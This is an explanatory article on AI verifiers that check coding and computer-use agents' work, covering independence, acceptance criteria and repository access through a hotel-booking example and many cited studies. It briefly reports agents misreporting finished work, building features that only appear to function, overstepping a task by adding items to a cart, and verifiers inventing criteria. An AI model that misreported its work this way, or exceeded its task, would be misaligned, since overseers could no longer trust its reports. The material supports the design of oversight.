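# Independence of AI verifiers: what information and authority a checking model needs

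## What an AI verifier is and what makes it independent

An AI verifier is a model that checks another model's work before anyone accepts it. Most of that work is software. Coding agents are language models that edit files and run commands in a loop until a task looks finished, and they now produce code faster than people can read it. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI concluded that nobody can assume a code-generating system is trustworthy or correct, so its work needs checking. Papers call the model that does the work an agent, generator, author or solver, and the checking model a critic, reviewer, judge or evaluator. Builder and verifier are plainer names for the two roles.

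People who set up such a check usually want the verifier to be independent of the builder. Independence is hard to define, because a verifier can be independent of the builder in one respect and completely dependent on it in another.

### A small example

Suppose a hotel's booking system charges guests for one night too few whenever their stay includes the night the clocks go forward. The system stores check-in and check-out as noon local time, counts the hours between them, divides by 24 and rounds down. A one-night stay over the clock change lasts 23 hours, so the system charges for zero nights. The owner asks a coding agent, the builder, to fix this and sets one condition, that the bill must show the number of nights between the check-in and check-out dates. Conditions that the work must meet before the owner accepts it are called acceptance criteria.

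The builder finds the line, changes "round down" to "round up" and writes a test for a March weekend. It then runs all the project's tests and reports that it has fixed the bug and that every test passes.

The harness now starts the verifier. A harness is the ordinary program around a model that gives it tools, passes messages and controls when it runs and stops. Whoever writes the harness decides what information the verifier receives. The harness can supply the diff, which lists the lines that the change adds and removes (here, one altered line and one new test), or the trajectory, which is the full record of the builder's run, including its messages, tool calls and the outputs they returned. Some harnesses also supply the whole repository (the project's code and its history) inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where the verifier can run the code without affecting anything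 outside. A verifier has a fresh context if it starts with none of the builder's conversation in its input.

The builder's report is correct that the tests pass, but the code still has a bug. When the clocks go back in October, a one-night stay lasts 25 hours, and 25 divided by 24 now rounds up to two nights. The builder's test could not reveal this because it rests on the same assumption as the fix, that short days are the whole problem. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists the fact that generated tests can share the agent's mistaken assumptions as one reason why even software, which is unusually easy to inspect, remains only partly checkable.

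A verifier that reads only the builder's report will probably accept the change, but one that tries an October date will see a guest paying double. A probe is a check that the verifier devises and runs itself, and a finding is one defect that it reports. The verdict is its overall decision (accept, reject or cannot tell), which here is to reject. The harness sends the finding back to the builder, which replaces the arithmetic on hours with a count of calendar dates. One cycle of review, report and revision is a round. The verifier then tries March and October again, finds nothing wrong and accepts. An October test that the owner kept where the builder could not see it would have been a hidden test. The owner also needs a stopping rule, which sets when review ends and who applies the rule, since a verifier can always look for one more problem.

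### Counting a verifier's mistakes

Accepting the round-up version would have been a false acceptance, a verdict that accepts faulty work. A false rejection is a verdict that rejects sound work. For example, the verifier might miscount the nights in its own probe and reject the calendar-date version as a result. *Veritas* (2026), in which coding agents write verifiers as programs, adds a third failure, where the agent never delivers a verifier. Its instructions therefore require the agent to always write the file and check that it loads.

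To see how the two mistakes relate, suppose the builder submits 100 changes, 20 of them faulty, and the verifier either accepts or rejects each one.

| | Verifier rejects | Verifier accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes | 15 | 5 (false acceptances) | 20 |
| Sound changes | 10 (false rejections) | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Recall is the share of faulty changes that the verifier rejects, 15 out of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of its rejections that are right, 15 out of 25, or 60%. The verifier lowers the share of faulty changes from 20% of what the builder submitted to about 7% of what it accepts, but it also rejects ten sound changes.

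Precision depends on the builder as well as the verifier. If the same verifier, with a 75% chance of catching a fault and a one-in-eight chance of rejecting sound work, checks a better builder that gets only 4 changes in 100 wrong, it catches 3 faults and wrongly rejects 12 sound changes. Its precision drops to 20%. Precision measured on one builder's work is therefore a poor guide to precision on another's. Readers also have to check whether a paper counts rejections or acceptances as hits. If acceptances are the hits, the results in the table give a precision of 93% and a recall of 87.5%.

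Precision and recall also apply to single findings. Precision is then the share of reported defects that are real, and recall is the share of real defects that the verifier reports. Recall is harder to measure because it requires knowing where the defects are. One way to know is to insert defects deliberately.

### From ranking answers to inspecting repositories

Learned verifiers had an early success in school arithmetic. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained one model to write solutions, sampled 100 attempts at each training problem, and labelled each attempt by whether its final answer was right. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict those labels. At test time, the verifier scored 100 new attempts at each problem and the system returned the one with the highest score. This raised performance about as much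 as a 30-fold increase in model size would have. The method had two problems that verifiers still have. The labels depended only on the final answer, so a right answer from bad reasoning counted as correct. Also, for the smaller verifier, extra candidates helped only up to about 400, after which results got worse. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a wider search finds more wrong solutions that the verifier mistakenly scores highly.

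OpenAI applied the idea to code with CriticGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained it to read a question and an answer and write a critique, with comments attached to quoted passages of the answer. To create training data, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had caught it in review. The contractors also had to confirm that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three tries. They then rated competing critiques, and the researchers trained CriticGPT on those ratings.

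CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the humans took a median of about fifty minutes per review and could run the code, which the critic could not. Sources differ on what one much-quoted figure compares. McAleese and colleagues write in their abstract that raters preferred model critiques to human ones in 63% of cases with naturally occurring errors, whereas OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives 63% as the rate at which CriticGPT's critiques were preferred to ChatGPT's. In another trial, the researchers ran the critic on training answers, most of them not code, that a first rater had marked "flawless". When it reported a problem, human reviewers agreed in 24% of cases that the problem seriously lowered the answer's rating. A second rater without a critique lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison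 somewhat favors the critic because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real defect but also more likely to include a false one, and McAleese and colleagues could not say which balance would be best. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. However, the code in these experiments was short, and the critic could not work with several files at once or look around a repository.

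Verifiers from 2025 on can examine code beyond what they are given. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes single-shot verification, where a model reasons from a fixed snapshot of code, from agentic verification, where it explores the repository with tools. OpenAI's code-review model also reads across the repository instead of judging only the diff.

### Four things "independent" can mean

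A person who joins a project to review it hasn't seen the work before, doesn't remember the builder's discussions, and makes her own kinds of mistakes. With an AI verifier, developers can set each of these conditions separately, as well as how much power its verdict has.

A verifier has its own evidence when it has facts about the work that do not come from the builder's account. The amount of such evidence varies. The verifier in *Agentic Code Reasoning* could take up to 100 steps through a repository to trace dependencies, but it could not run the project's code or tests. It could run small separate scripts to check how Python behaves. In the hotel example, such a verifier might well find the October problem by reading the code, but it could not run the code to see the wrong bill.

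*SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) compares two verifiers that differ only in the evidence they receive. Both get the same record of an agent's run and the same candidate next actions. The "blind" verifier sees only the text of each action, while the other also sees the output each action would produce. In the published case, they had to judge whether the agent should patch some faulty code at once or first recheck the reported cases without changing anything. The verifiers disagreed, and the reference answer was to recheck. The case shows that evidence and context are separate inputs, but one decision from one run cannot show how much the evidence helps.

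The verifier also needs access to the evidence its checks rely on. In *Veritas*, the agent that writes a check explores its own environment and tends to assume that the verifier will see the same things, but the verifier runs later and on different material. *Veritas* therefore lists the verifier's inputs at the top and requires every check to rely on something in that list.

A verifier has its own context when it starts without the builder's conversation. If it continues that conversation, its input includes a long discussion of short March days and a confident explanation of why rounding up solves them. But a fresh verifier still has no evidence of its own if the harness gives it only the diff and the builder's test results, which include the same passing March test.

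A verifier has its own source of error if it is a different model from the builder and makes different mistakes. The well-known systems are less independent in this respect than their designs may suggest. McAleese and colleagues started CriticGPT and the ChatGPT models in their experiments from the same checkpoint, meaning the same saved state of a partly trained model. Cobbe and colleagues separated their verifier from their generator to keep the generator from overfitting (learning its training examples too closely), but both models came from the GPT-3 family, by default at the same size. OpenAI's repository-wide reviewer is perhaps the clearest case of one kind of independence without another. Trębacz (2025), *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, said in a talk that the reviewer and the code generator are part of the same Codex model, and that reviewing with the whole repository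 still did significantly better than reviewing the diff alone. So a verifier can gain from its own evidence while sharing the builder's blind spots. It is just as easy to build the reverse, by giving another company's model the builder's closing summary and asking it whether the work is done. Errors can be correlated across different models too, so whether a different model errs differently has to be measured.

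A verifier has its own authority when its verdict has an effect that the builder cannot cancel. The 2021 arithmetic verifier had full authority, because the answer it ranked highest became the final answer, though it had only the text of the solutions to go on. CriticGPT had no authority, since it advised human raters, who commonly struck out some of its comments. In the hotel example, the owner could set up a different model with a fresh context and a sandbox, but let the builder call it as an optional tool and ignore the October finding. That verifier would have every element of independence except authority. If she instead told the builder to review its own work in the same conversation, and had the harness block the change on a "reject", the review would have authority but no other element of independence.

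### What engineers meant by independence

Software engineers were debating verifier independence long before language models, under the name independent verification and validation (IV&V). In NASA's *IV&V Overview*, verification means checking whether the team is building the product right, and validation means checking whether it is building the right product. The professional body IEEE has a standard for the practice, number 1012, which dates back to IEEE (1986). The 2004 edition, IEEE (2005), defines independence by three parameters. The edition now in force is IEEE (2025), published in August of that year, but NASA still gives the same three parameters.

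Technical independence requires reviewers who took no part in developing the software. They should "formulate [their] own understanding of the problem" and use their own test and analysis tools. They may share tools such as compilers, or simulators that would cost too much to build twice, but they must first test any shared tool in case it hides the errors they are looking for. Managerial independence requires a separate organisation to run the review. That organisation chooses what to examine, how and when, and reports its findings to the developers and programme management at the same time, without needing the developers' permission. Financial independence means that the developers do not control the review's budget, so they cannot cut its funding when a deadline slips.

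Technical independence combines three of the four senses above, namely evidence, context and source of error. Combining them made sense when verifiers were people. IEEE assumes that two independent sources are unlikely to produce similar errors when it discusses checking software against a separately built prototype. That assumption fits two copies of one model poorly. Managerial independence is close to authority, but only over what to examine and whom to tell. Financial independence has a less obvious counterpart in the verifier's allowance of computing time. If the builder and verifier share one allowance, a long build leaves little time for the check.

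IEEE allows for different degrees of independence. It describes five common arrangements, from the "classical" one, with a fully separate organisation, to "embedded" staff who work beside the developers and mainly check that everyone follows procedure. Regulations and other standards generally require the classical form where failure could kill people or end the mission. In the looser forms, reviewers who sit with the developers give faster feedback, and a company's own staff already know the system. But those staff may overlook an error because they share the assumptions that hid it from the developers, a problem that checking models can also have. NASA's *SWE-141* also requires independent verification and validation (IV&V) only for certain projects. Programme managers must arrange it for all projects in NASA's top category, some in the next category, and any others that a mission directorate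 selects.

This independence does not include the right to accept the product. *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (US National Academies, 1993) counted everyone in the checking effort except the developers as part of IV&V. It called independence the "most misunderstood" characteristic of IV&V and described it as freedom to operate without interference or restraint. That freedom covers examining the product and reporting on it. Under the 2004 standard, the reviewers make recommendations on whether to proceed and on acceptance, but the decision belongs to the acquirer, the party buying or commissioning the system. NASA likewise sends its reports to "decision makers", such as programme managers. In the Tech Briefs interview *Bill Jackson*, Jackson said that his IV&V team at NASA has to present an assurance statement at a final review held by the chief engineer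 and the chief safety and mission assurance officer.

The acquirer will make the final decision, but it also has to state its acceptance criteria well before that review. IEEE lists these criteria among the documents that reviewers need when they first draw up their plan.

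## Writing the acceptance criteria

Without the original request, a verifier can judge only whether code looks sensible. Suppose the harness shows it only the hotel's first repair, which changed "round down" to "round up". The verifier can see that the line is valid code and that the new test passes. It can't tell that the bill should count calendar dates, because only the owner's condition mentions them. GitLab, which sells a software development platform, advises teams to define acceptance criteria before anyone writes code. The reviewer can then check whether the code does what the team defined, rather than whether it looks reasonable. GitLab argues for this practice but gives no data to support it.

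Omissions are the hardest errors to catch, because work the builder never did doesn't appear in the diff. The verifier can notice them only by comparing the diff with a statement of what the change should include, and even then it often misses them.

### How verifiers miss missing work

In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a main set of 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to resolve reported issues in ten open-source Python projects, taken from the SWE-bench family of benchmarks. They labelled each attempt by running the project's official tests, which neither the builder nor the verifier could see. They found that 101 attempts were defective, and 76 of those were omissions, such as a missing branch or check.

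One request was to make a certain database search in Django, a framework for building websites, accept only the values true and false. The builder added a guard that tested whether the value was `True` or `False`, and wrote a test for it. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so the guard still let 1 through. The patch was wrong even though it edited the right place and looked careful.

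Six models served as verifiers, from Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion parameters) to GPT-4.1. Each voted accept, reject or uncertain five times per patch, and the majority decided the verdict. Even in the condition called "patch only", the verifier received the text of the issue, so the study shows how much verifiers overlook when they have the request, and does not test what happens when it is missing. Llama accepted all nine omissions in a design set of 32 attempts, which the researchers used to choose their settings. GPT-4.1 caught 27%, which probably means three of the set's eleven defects of all kinds, since no share of nine comes to 27%. In two further sets, the builder submitted no change 137 times. Llama accepted 64 of these empty submissions, while GPT-4.1 answered "uncertain" to 126.

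Adding the builder's raw trajectory did not solve the problem. Guo and colleagues then tried structured notes, which group the changed code by requirement and list possible but unverified gaps. With these notes, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of defects on the design set but rejected 86% of the sound patches.

A separate experiment tested whether verifiers do better when they are told exactly what is missing. The researchers took correct official fixes and deleted one piece from each. In 15 cases they deleted a branch of logic, and the code still ran without it, so the syntax did not reveal the deletion.

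| Verifier | Omissions caught with structured notes | With the missing item named as well |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 40% | 100% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 13% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7% | 100% |

An empty section in the same format did not produce the gain, so the gain came from the named item. But the researchers knew what was missing only because they had removed it themselves. All 15 patches were also faulty, so a verifier that believed every note would have scored 100%. A model can propose missing items for real patches, but Guo and colleagues report that without an independent check, its proposals cause the same false alarms as before.

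So even a small model can use a correct and specific condition, but people may not be able to write that condition in advance. The Django request already required the search to reject non-boolean values. The verifier needed to be told specifically to reject the number 1, a case that is easy to overlook.

A condition is also worth little if nothing can settle whether it holds. Guo and colleagues call a requirement "groundable" when an independent check available to the verifier can settle it. They gave the verifiers the official test results on 122 attempts kept out of the design set, and five of the six improved on both kinds of error. GPT-4.1 went from catching 69% of defects and rejecting 62% of sound patches to no mistakes at all. Llama caught 98% and rejected no sound patch. (The exception, Qwen-2.5-72B, often claimed that tests had failed while quoting the line that reported a pass.)

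The official tests aren't available in ordinary use, so the researchers also built a cascade of checks that works without them. It rejects empty patches and patches that cause static errors, then writes a test that must fail on the old code and runs it on the patched code. Llama judges the remaining patches. On 121 of those attempts, the cascade caught 76% of defects but rejected 66% of sound patches, which is far too many for a gate. Rejecting a patch that failed its generated test was right 82% of the time, but accepting one that passed was right only 30% of the time.

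### From a request to a list of conditions

Suppose the hotel owner now writes, "Let guests cancel online so they stop phoning us." The harness should store that sentence word for word and give it to the verifier along with the acceptance criteria derived from it. Otherwise the verifier cannot tell which criteria the owner set and which a model added. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls the added ones "phantom criteria". It describes a verifier for agents that operate websites. In one task, the agents had to find a live music event on Eventbrite and songs by its artists on Spotify. An early version of the verifier also required ticket information and web links, so it marked down agents that had done what the user asked.

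The next step is to split the request into conditions that the verifier can check one at a time. Rosset and colleagues found that overlapping criteria punish one mistake twice. If an agent names the wrong neighbourhood and then searches for hotels there, it loses points on both counts. After one or two questions to the owner, her request might become this list:

| | Condition | Status | Where it comes from |
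|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A guest can cancel a booking on the website without contacting staff | Mandatory | The request |
| 2 | After cancelling, the guest sees a message that confirms it | Mandatory | Inferred from the request |
| 3 | A guest cannot cancel anyone else's booking | Mandatory | Unstated, but safe to assume |
| 4 | The guest gets a full refund up to 48 hours before check-in and none after that | Mandatory | The owner's answer |
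| 5 | Reception receives an email about each cancellation | Optional | The owner's answer |

The builder could satisfy condition 2 with a button that displays the message and does nothing else. Anthropic describes a similar failure in a 2026 engineering post, where its model Claude built a music program whose record button switched on and off but never captured any sound. A better condition 2 would be that another guest can book the same room for the same nights after the cancellation. The verifier can check that by cancelling a booking and then making a new one for the same room and nights.

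A prompt in *Rubricon* (2026), a system for writing and refining criteria, suggests a way to find gaps in the criteria before work starts. A model writes a response that satisfies the current list, and a reviewer notes what the response still lacks. Another model turns the valid gaps into new criteria and drops any that matter only to that response. Trying the finished checks on real code also helps. The pipeline in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) runs some of its acceptance checks on valid alternative solutions and on deliberately faulty ones. A check is too narrow if it fails a valid alternative and too weak if it passes a faulty solution.

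A condition is mandatory only if work that fails it is rejected. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) gives each criterion a weight of 3 (must have), 2 (important) or 1 (nice to have). A patch's score is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight. This works for picking the best of several patches, which is the paper's purpose, but it is a poor rule for acceptance. If the owner's four mandatory conditions weigh 3 each and the optional one weighs 1, a cancellation page that never refunds anybody scores 10 out of 13, or 0.77. The paper used 0.7 as its acceptance threshold when comparing scores with tests, so the page would pass. Anthropic's harness instead set a hard threshold for every criterion and failed the work if it missed any of them. A condition that the verifier could not check should not count as met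 either. *DuMateBench* (2026), a benchmark of office-style workflows, gives unassessed criteria zero for this reason.

The list then has to stay fixed while the builder works. Early versions of Rosset and colleagues' verifier wrote the criteria and scored the agent in a single step, which produced criteria that were lenient enough for the agent to meet or that matched what it had happened to do. The researchers separated the steps, so the model now writes criteria from the task alone. They informally estimate that better criteria accounted for about half of the verifier's total gain in agreement with human judges.

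Some changes are still legitimate. Rosset and colleagues mark some criteria as conditional from the start. If the user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones when the shop has no organic, the verifier learns which criterion applies only after the attempt. They also let the verifier add a penalty for harmful side effects that nobody foresaw, such as when an agent that was only supposed to compare shipping costs put the product in the shopping cart. The builder and the verifier can propose other changes, but the person who made the request should approve them, and the harness should record the old wording, the new wording and the reason. The reason for this rule is that a builder who could edit the criteria could turn any failure into a pass, though no experiment here tests the rule.

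### Who should write the list

The user knows what she wants but tends to leave out what seems obvious to her. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark of software documentation, compared criteria that project maintainers and models wrote independently for the same tasks. The models' lists covered 90.9% of the maintainers' 242 criteria, while the maintainers' lists covered only 59.8% of the models' 361. Of the 137 criteria that the maintainers lacked, 76 were routine or defensive checks of the kind that reviewers often leave implicit. Condition 3 in the hotel list is one such check. The experts often agreed with the additions when they saw them. But the models also missed 17 of the maintainers' criteria entirely, and only a user can supply those.

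If the builder writes the list, any misreading of the request goes into both the work and the standard for judging it. The builder that thought only of short March days would have written a condition about March. A related risk arises in *SWE-VERIFIER*, where the model that writes the checklist has already seen the builder's proposed action. The checklist prompt therefore specifies that matching the builder's command or approach is not enough to count as success. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared verifiers that drew their checks from the task alone with verifiers that also used the builder's claims. The task-only verifiers produced average gains that were 1 to 1.5 percentage points larger in three of four comparisons, but in the fourth their gain was 2.2 points smaller, so the advantage is slight.

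Raghavendra and colleagues had a model on the verifier's side write the criteria. It explored the repository, then listed what a good patch should do. A second model graded 16 candidate patches for each problem against that list. Choosing the top-scoring patch solved 40.6% of problems with one builder and 54.2% with another. The best rival method, a model that judged patches directly, solved 37.1% and 50.2%. When the same model wrote criteria from the request without seeing the repository, the solve rates fell by 4.0 and 1.4 points, and the criteria became vague. One required a change to the code that handles relational operators, while the version written with access to the repository named the class and the method to add.

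A model that has studied the code writes more precise criteria, but it also starts to prescribe how the builder should write the fix. The human-written fixes that the projects had adopted, all of which pass the official tests, scored only 0.82 on average against the criteria from Claude Sonnet 4.5, losing points mainly where the criteria prescribed which files to edit. For patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7, GPT-5 classed 54% of the failed criteria as useful, often because the patch missed the root cause or an edge case, and 46% as redundant, over-specified or otherwise unhelpful. This split is only a rough guide because a model made the classification.

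In Anthropic's harness, the builder and verifier agree on the acceptance criteria. A planning model first expands the user's one to four sentences into a product specification. Before each stage of the work, called a sprint, the builder proposes what it will build and how to verify success. The verifier reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree on a "sprint contract". The builder writes code only after they agree. The contracts were detailed. In a project to build a video-game maker, one sprint had 27 criteria for the level editor alone. The engineer who built the harness reports that the verifier's findings were specific enough to act on without further investigation.

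Negotiation lets the builder point out conditions that make no technical sense, and lets the verifier object to conditions that are too easy. But both are Claude models, and the user takes no part. The planner had turned a one-sentence request into 16 features, including sound effects and an AI-assisted level designer that the user never mentioned, and these carried over into the contracts. Anthropic also didn't test the contracts separately. The full harness produced a playable game and a single agent did not, at more than 20 times the single agent's cost, but the harness's planner and its verifier, which clicked through the running program, may also have contributed. When a stronger model became available, the engineer removed the sprints, and presumably the contracts with them.

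The most defensible arrangement is to have a model with access to the repository draft the list of criteria and the user correct and approve it. *DuMateBench* comes close to this. A model drafts the criteria, people review them for clarity and coverage, and the list is frozen before anyone evaluates any output. The builder can comment on the draft but should not take part in approving it.

### When the request leaves things out

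Someone still has to notice that the owner never mentioned refunds, and current agents seldom ask about missing requirements. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents operate a computer for simulated users who leave some requirements unsaid. Most omissions were in tasks that involved looking up information, and only two models asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of those cases, GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%). Of 609 questions from all models, only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated and the rest were not about any requirement.

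Even a good question can fail, because users do not always know the answer. One agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024, so all four attempts failed. An agent that looks at the material first can ask a better question. The test in *SWE-Clar* (2026) allows coding agents to inspect the files and question a simulated client for as long as they like, but they may not write the software until the questions end.

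*Asking What Matters* (2026) finds, however, that performance on software tasks often levels off or drops as the number of questions grows, because irrelevant answers clutter the builder's input. The user also has to write all those answers. *RealSWE* (2026) suggests that the most useful missing fact about a bug is the behaviour the user wants, while for a new feature it is the user's reason for wanting it. The hotel owner's reason is helpful because, if the aim is fewer phone calls, guests need to find out about their refund on the page.

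If nobody can ask the owner, the model can write its assumption into the acceptance criteria and continue. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which covers research agents, sorts responses to a vague request into three kinds: the agent asks, it states an assumption and proceeds, or it shows no sign of noticing. The owner can read and correct a stated assumption in a few seconds, but she won't see an unnoticed one until she gets a finished cancellation page with the wrong refund policy.

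### Judgement calls that no list captures

A serious objection to writing acceptance criteria in advance is that programmers discover many requirements only while they work. They may not consider how much speed to give up for security, or what to do with a half-completed payment, until someone sees the design. A list written beforehand will either omit such questions or settle them badly. People also disagree about finished work. In Rosset and colleagues' study, two annotators judged whether an agent had succeeded at the same 106 web tasks and disagreed on 22 of them. For example, if a user asks for a restaurant table through one booking site and the agent books it through another, people will differ on whether the agent succeeded.

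Written criteria can capture some matters of judgement. For web design, Anthropic replaced the question of whether a page is beautiful with four criteria: coherence, originality, technical craft and usability. Its engineer then calibrated the verifier with scored examples that matched his own taste. The phrase "museum quality" in the criteria unexpectedly pushed designs towards one particular look. Written criteria also did not let the verifier judge every quality. Claude cannot hear, so its reviews of a music program were of little use in judging how the music sounded.

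When the acceptance criteria don't cover a case, the verifier should report the ambiguity instead of guessing what the user intended. Suppose it finds that a guest with a three-night booking cannot cancel just the last night, and the owner's request does not settle whether that is a defect. If the verifier rejects the page, it has invented a criterion, and if it accepts without comment, it has made a decision that belongs to the owner. It should return "cannot tell" on that point, with both readings of the request and what each would require.

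This answer has two drawbacks. A verifier cannot report an ambiguity that it fails to notice, and one that reports every doubt leaves the user to do the whole review. In Guo and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 with structured notes answered "uncertain" on 40 of 61 correct patches. A sensible limit is to report an ambiguity only when the two readings would lead to different verdicts. Under that limit, nobody asks the owner about the colour of the cancel button, but she does have to decide about the last night, and her answer becomes condition 6.

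## Giving the verifier the repository and the means to run the work

The acceptance criteria define what the verifier should check, but it also needs the means to check it. The table sets out five levels of access, using the hotel's new cancellation page as an example. Each level lets the verifier find a defect it would miss at the previous level.

| What the verifier gets | A defect it can now find | Why the level below hides it |
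|---|---|---|
| The diff | The cancel button displays a message and does nothing else | The builder reported that cancellation works |
| The diff with nearby code | The refund uses the full price, although the same function worked out a discounted price thirty lines earlier | Those earlier lines did not change, so the diff leaves them out |
| The whole repository, to read | A nightly program still charges guests who have cancelled | The program is in a file that the builder never touched |
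| A sandbox, to run the work | The installed email library rejects the confirmation message, and the page crashes before it saves the cancellation | The code looks correct to a reader |
| The live state that the work changed | The builder ran a script to update 9,000 existing bookings, and it stopped halfway | The script works on the sandbox's small set of test bookings |

### How often the diff is enough

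Reviewers need only the diff for about half of what they find. In *AACR-Bench*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked engineers to label 1,505 review comments by how much code a reviewer would need to see to make them. The diff was enough for 754, another 518 needed the whole file, and 233 needed the wider repository. The labels are imprecise, though, since a model that saw only the diff and the change's title and description still made 39% of the comments labelled as needing the repository. Models also wrote most of the comments, and engineers then checked them, so the collection may contain too few of the defects that models have trouble finding.

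Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, traced human-confirmed bugs back to the pull requests (proposed changes awaiting review) that introduced them. In open-source projects, 46.1% of the bugs were visible in the diff, compared with only 22.8% in two very large repositories belonging to one company.

### What OpenAI found

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI note that reviewing little more than the diff is fastest but often misses how a change interacts with the rest of the codebase. They gave GPT-5 access to the repository and the ability to execute code, and had human evaluators judge its reviews of recent commits from popular open-source projects. With only the diff, GPT-5 made many high-impact comments but also raised many false alarms. With the extra access, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. A reviewer that reports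 more problems usually catches more real ones but also raises more false alarms, as happened with CriticGPT. The improvement in both therefore suggests that GPT-5 had been guessing about code that it could now look up.

These results warrant caution, partly because OpenAI was evaluating its own product and the numbers appear only in the post's charts. The researchers describe the effect of repository access and execution together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Part of the final reviewer's improvement also came from dedicated training in code review. The human judgements were difficult to make, too. In a talk about the work, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to tell whether a comment on someone else's code was correct. She had sometimes dismissed a comment on her own old code, then found after an hour of digging that it was right.

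### When more context made reviews worse

Other experiments suggest that extra code can distract a reviewer. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight models on three versions of the same 100 pull requests. The first version contained the diff and a summary of the main changes. The second added surrounding code, and the third also added the outlines of tests. All eight models scored lower with the third version than with the first. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, fell from 0.190 to 0.122 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the issues human reviewers raised and penalises invented ones. Its score fell most on issues that depend on unchanged code in the same file, which the surrounding code should have helped it find.

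Kumar concludes that models lose track of the changed lines when changed and unchanged code arrive in one block of text, and he advises developers to supply only the diff. That advice goes further than the experiment, which did not test a verifier that could search a repository. Even the fullest version of the input was only about 2,500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). A program had chosen the extra code in advance, and the models had no tools for looking at anything else.

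Pasting carefully selected code alongside a diff can improve a review. *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (Sun, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,438 changes to Go code. A review succeeded if at least one of its comments led to exactly the code change that the human developers made. Reviews of the diff alone succeeded 21.8% of the time. Adding the function around the change, along with similar code from other files in the same piece of work, raised this to 25.6%. In one case, a new function for deleting test data used an outdated version of an interface. With only the diff, the model gave generic advice about checking that the data existed. When it also saw the matching function for creating the data, which used the newer version, it pointed out the mismatch.

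But adding the definitions and uses of every name in the changed lines brought no further gain. The researchers got their best result, 28.0%, by combining these comments with those from the diff-only review, so the extra code had made the model miss some issues it otherwise found. Part of this gain may come from the length of the combined list, which averaged 7.2 comments per change, because each comment is another chance to match.

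Letting the model choose what to read changes the results again. In the AACR-Bench study, Zhang and colleagues also ran models inside Claude Code, a harness that lets them explore the repository. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, precision rose from 8.7% to 39.9%, but recall fell from 42.9% to 10.1%. The model went from 1.7 comments per patch to about one for every eleven patches. Four other models in the same harness reached 10% to 15% precision and found fewer than 5% of the issues. Much of the difference seems to come from how readily a model comments in a given harness, so the comparison is a poor test of repository access.

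A verifier can also open the right file without understanding it. All the reviewers that Yang and colleagues tested could explore a sandboxed copy of the repository. They opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs and reported something about that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. The best model, Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs in open-source projects within its first five findings. Results were up to 25.5% worse on the company's repositories. A smaller share of the bugs there was visible in the diff, which explained about a fifth of the gap. Some of the remaining difficulty may come from project knowledge that isn't obvious from the code. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) recommends writing down a project's rules, for example in a file of instructions for agents, so that automated reviewers can apply them.

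### Running the code

Verifiers that can run code seldom do. In Yang and colleagues' study, reviewers used 75% of their turns to read and search, and only 8% to run code. They therefore depend on what other people wrote about the code. In one change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition. The models relied on a code comment and the change's description, which both stated the intended behaviour, but the code did something else.

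Claude Opus 5 ran code somewhat more often than the GPT models, which helped it find a few bugs that the others missed. While reviewing a change to yt-dlp, a program that downloads videos, it fetched about 25 archived web pages and ran the new code on some of them. The code found video identifiers on only two of the nine livestream pages tested. In another project, the model installed the development tools, built a small test program and confirmed that the finished package lacked a required library file. These are selected cases, and the study did not compare the same model with and without code execution. Still, a harness can easily encourage a verifier to run code by requiring it to report a command and its output for every condition about how the program behaves.

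### Inspecting what the work changed

When an agent operates a phone or desktop computer, its work may leave no diff to read. The agent changes settings, files and records, and the last screen may not show whether those changes took effect. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a verifier for such agents that chooses its own inspections.

VeriCUA starts after the agent has finished. It checks which applications are on the machine and where they keep their data, then writes a list of requirements and marks each one as mandatory or optional. After each inspection, it uses the result to decide what to inspect next. If edited text appears on the screen, for example, VeriCUA might read the file to see whether the application saved it. The same procedure works on a recording of the agent's screens and actions, although the verifier can then inspect only what the recording contains.

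The harness labels each piece of evidence by its source. A database record counts as an observation, while the agent's statement that it has finished counts only as a claim. A claim can suggest where to look but cannot establish that a requirement holds. On a live machine, VeriCUA needs one observation of stored data to confirm a requirement and two separate checks to refute it. If neither happens, the requirement remains unknown. VeriCUA accepts the run when every mandatory requirement holds, rejects it when any of them fails, and otherwise abstains.

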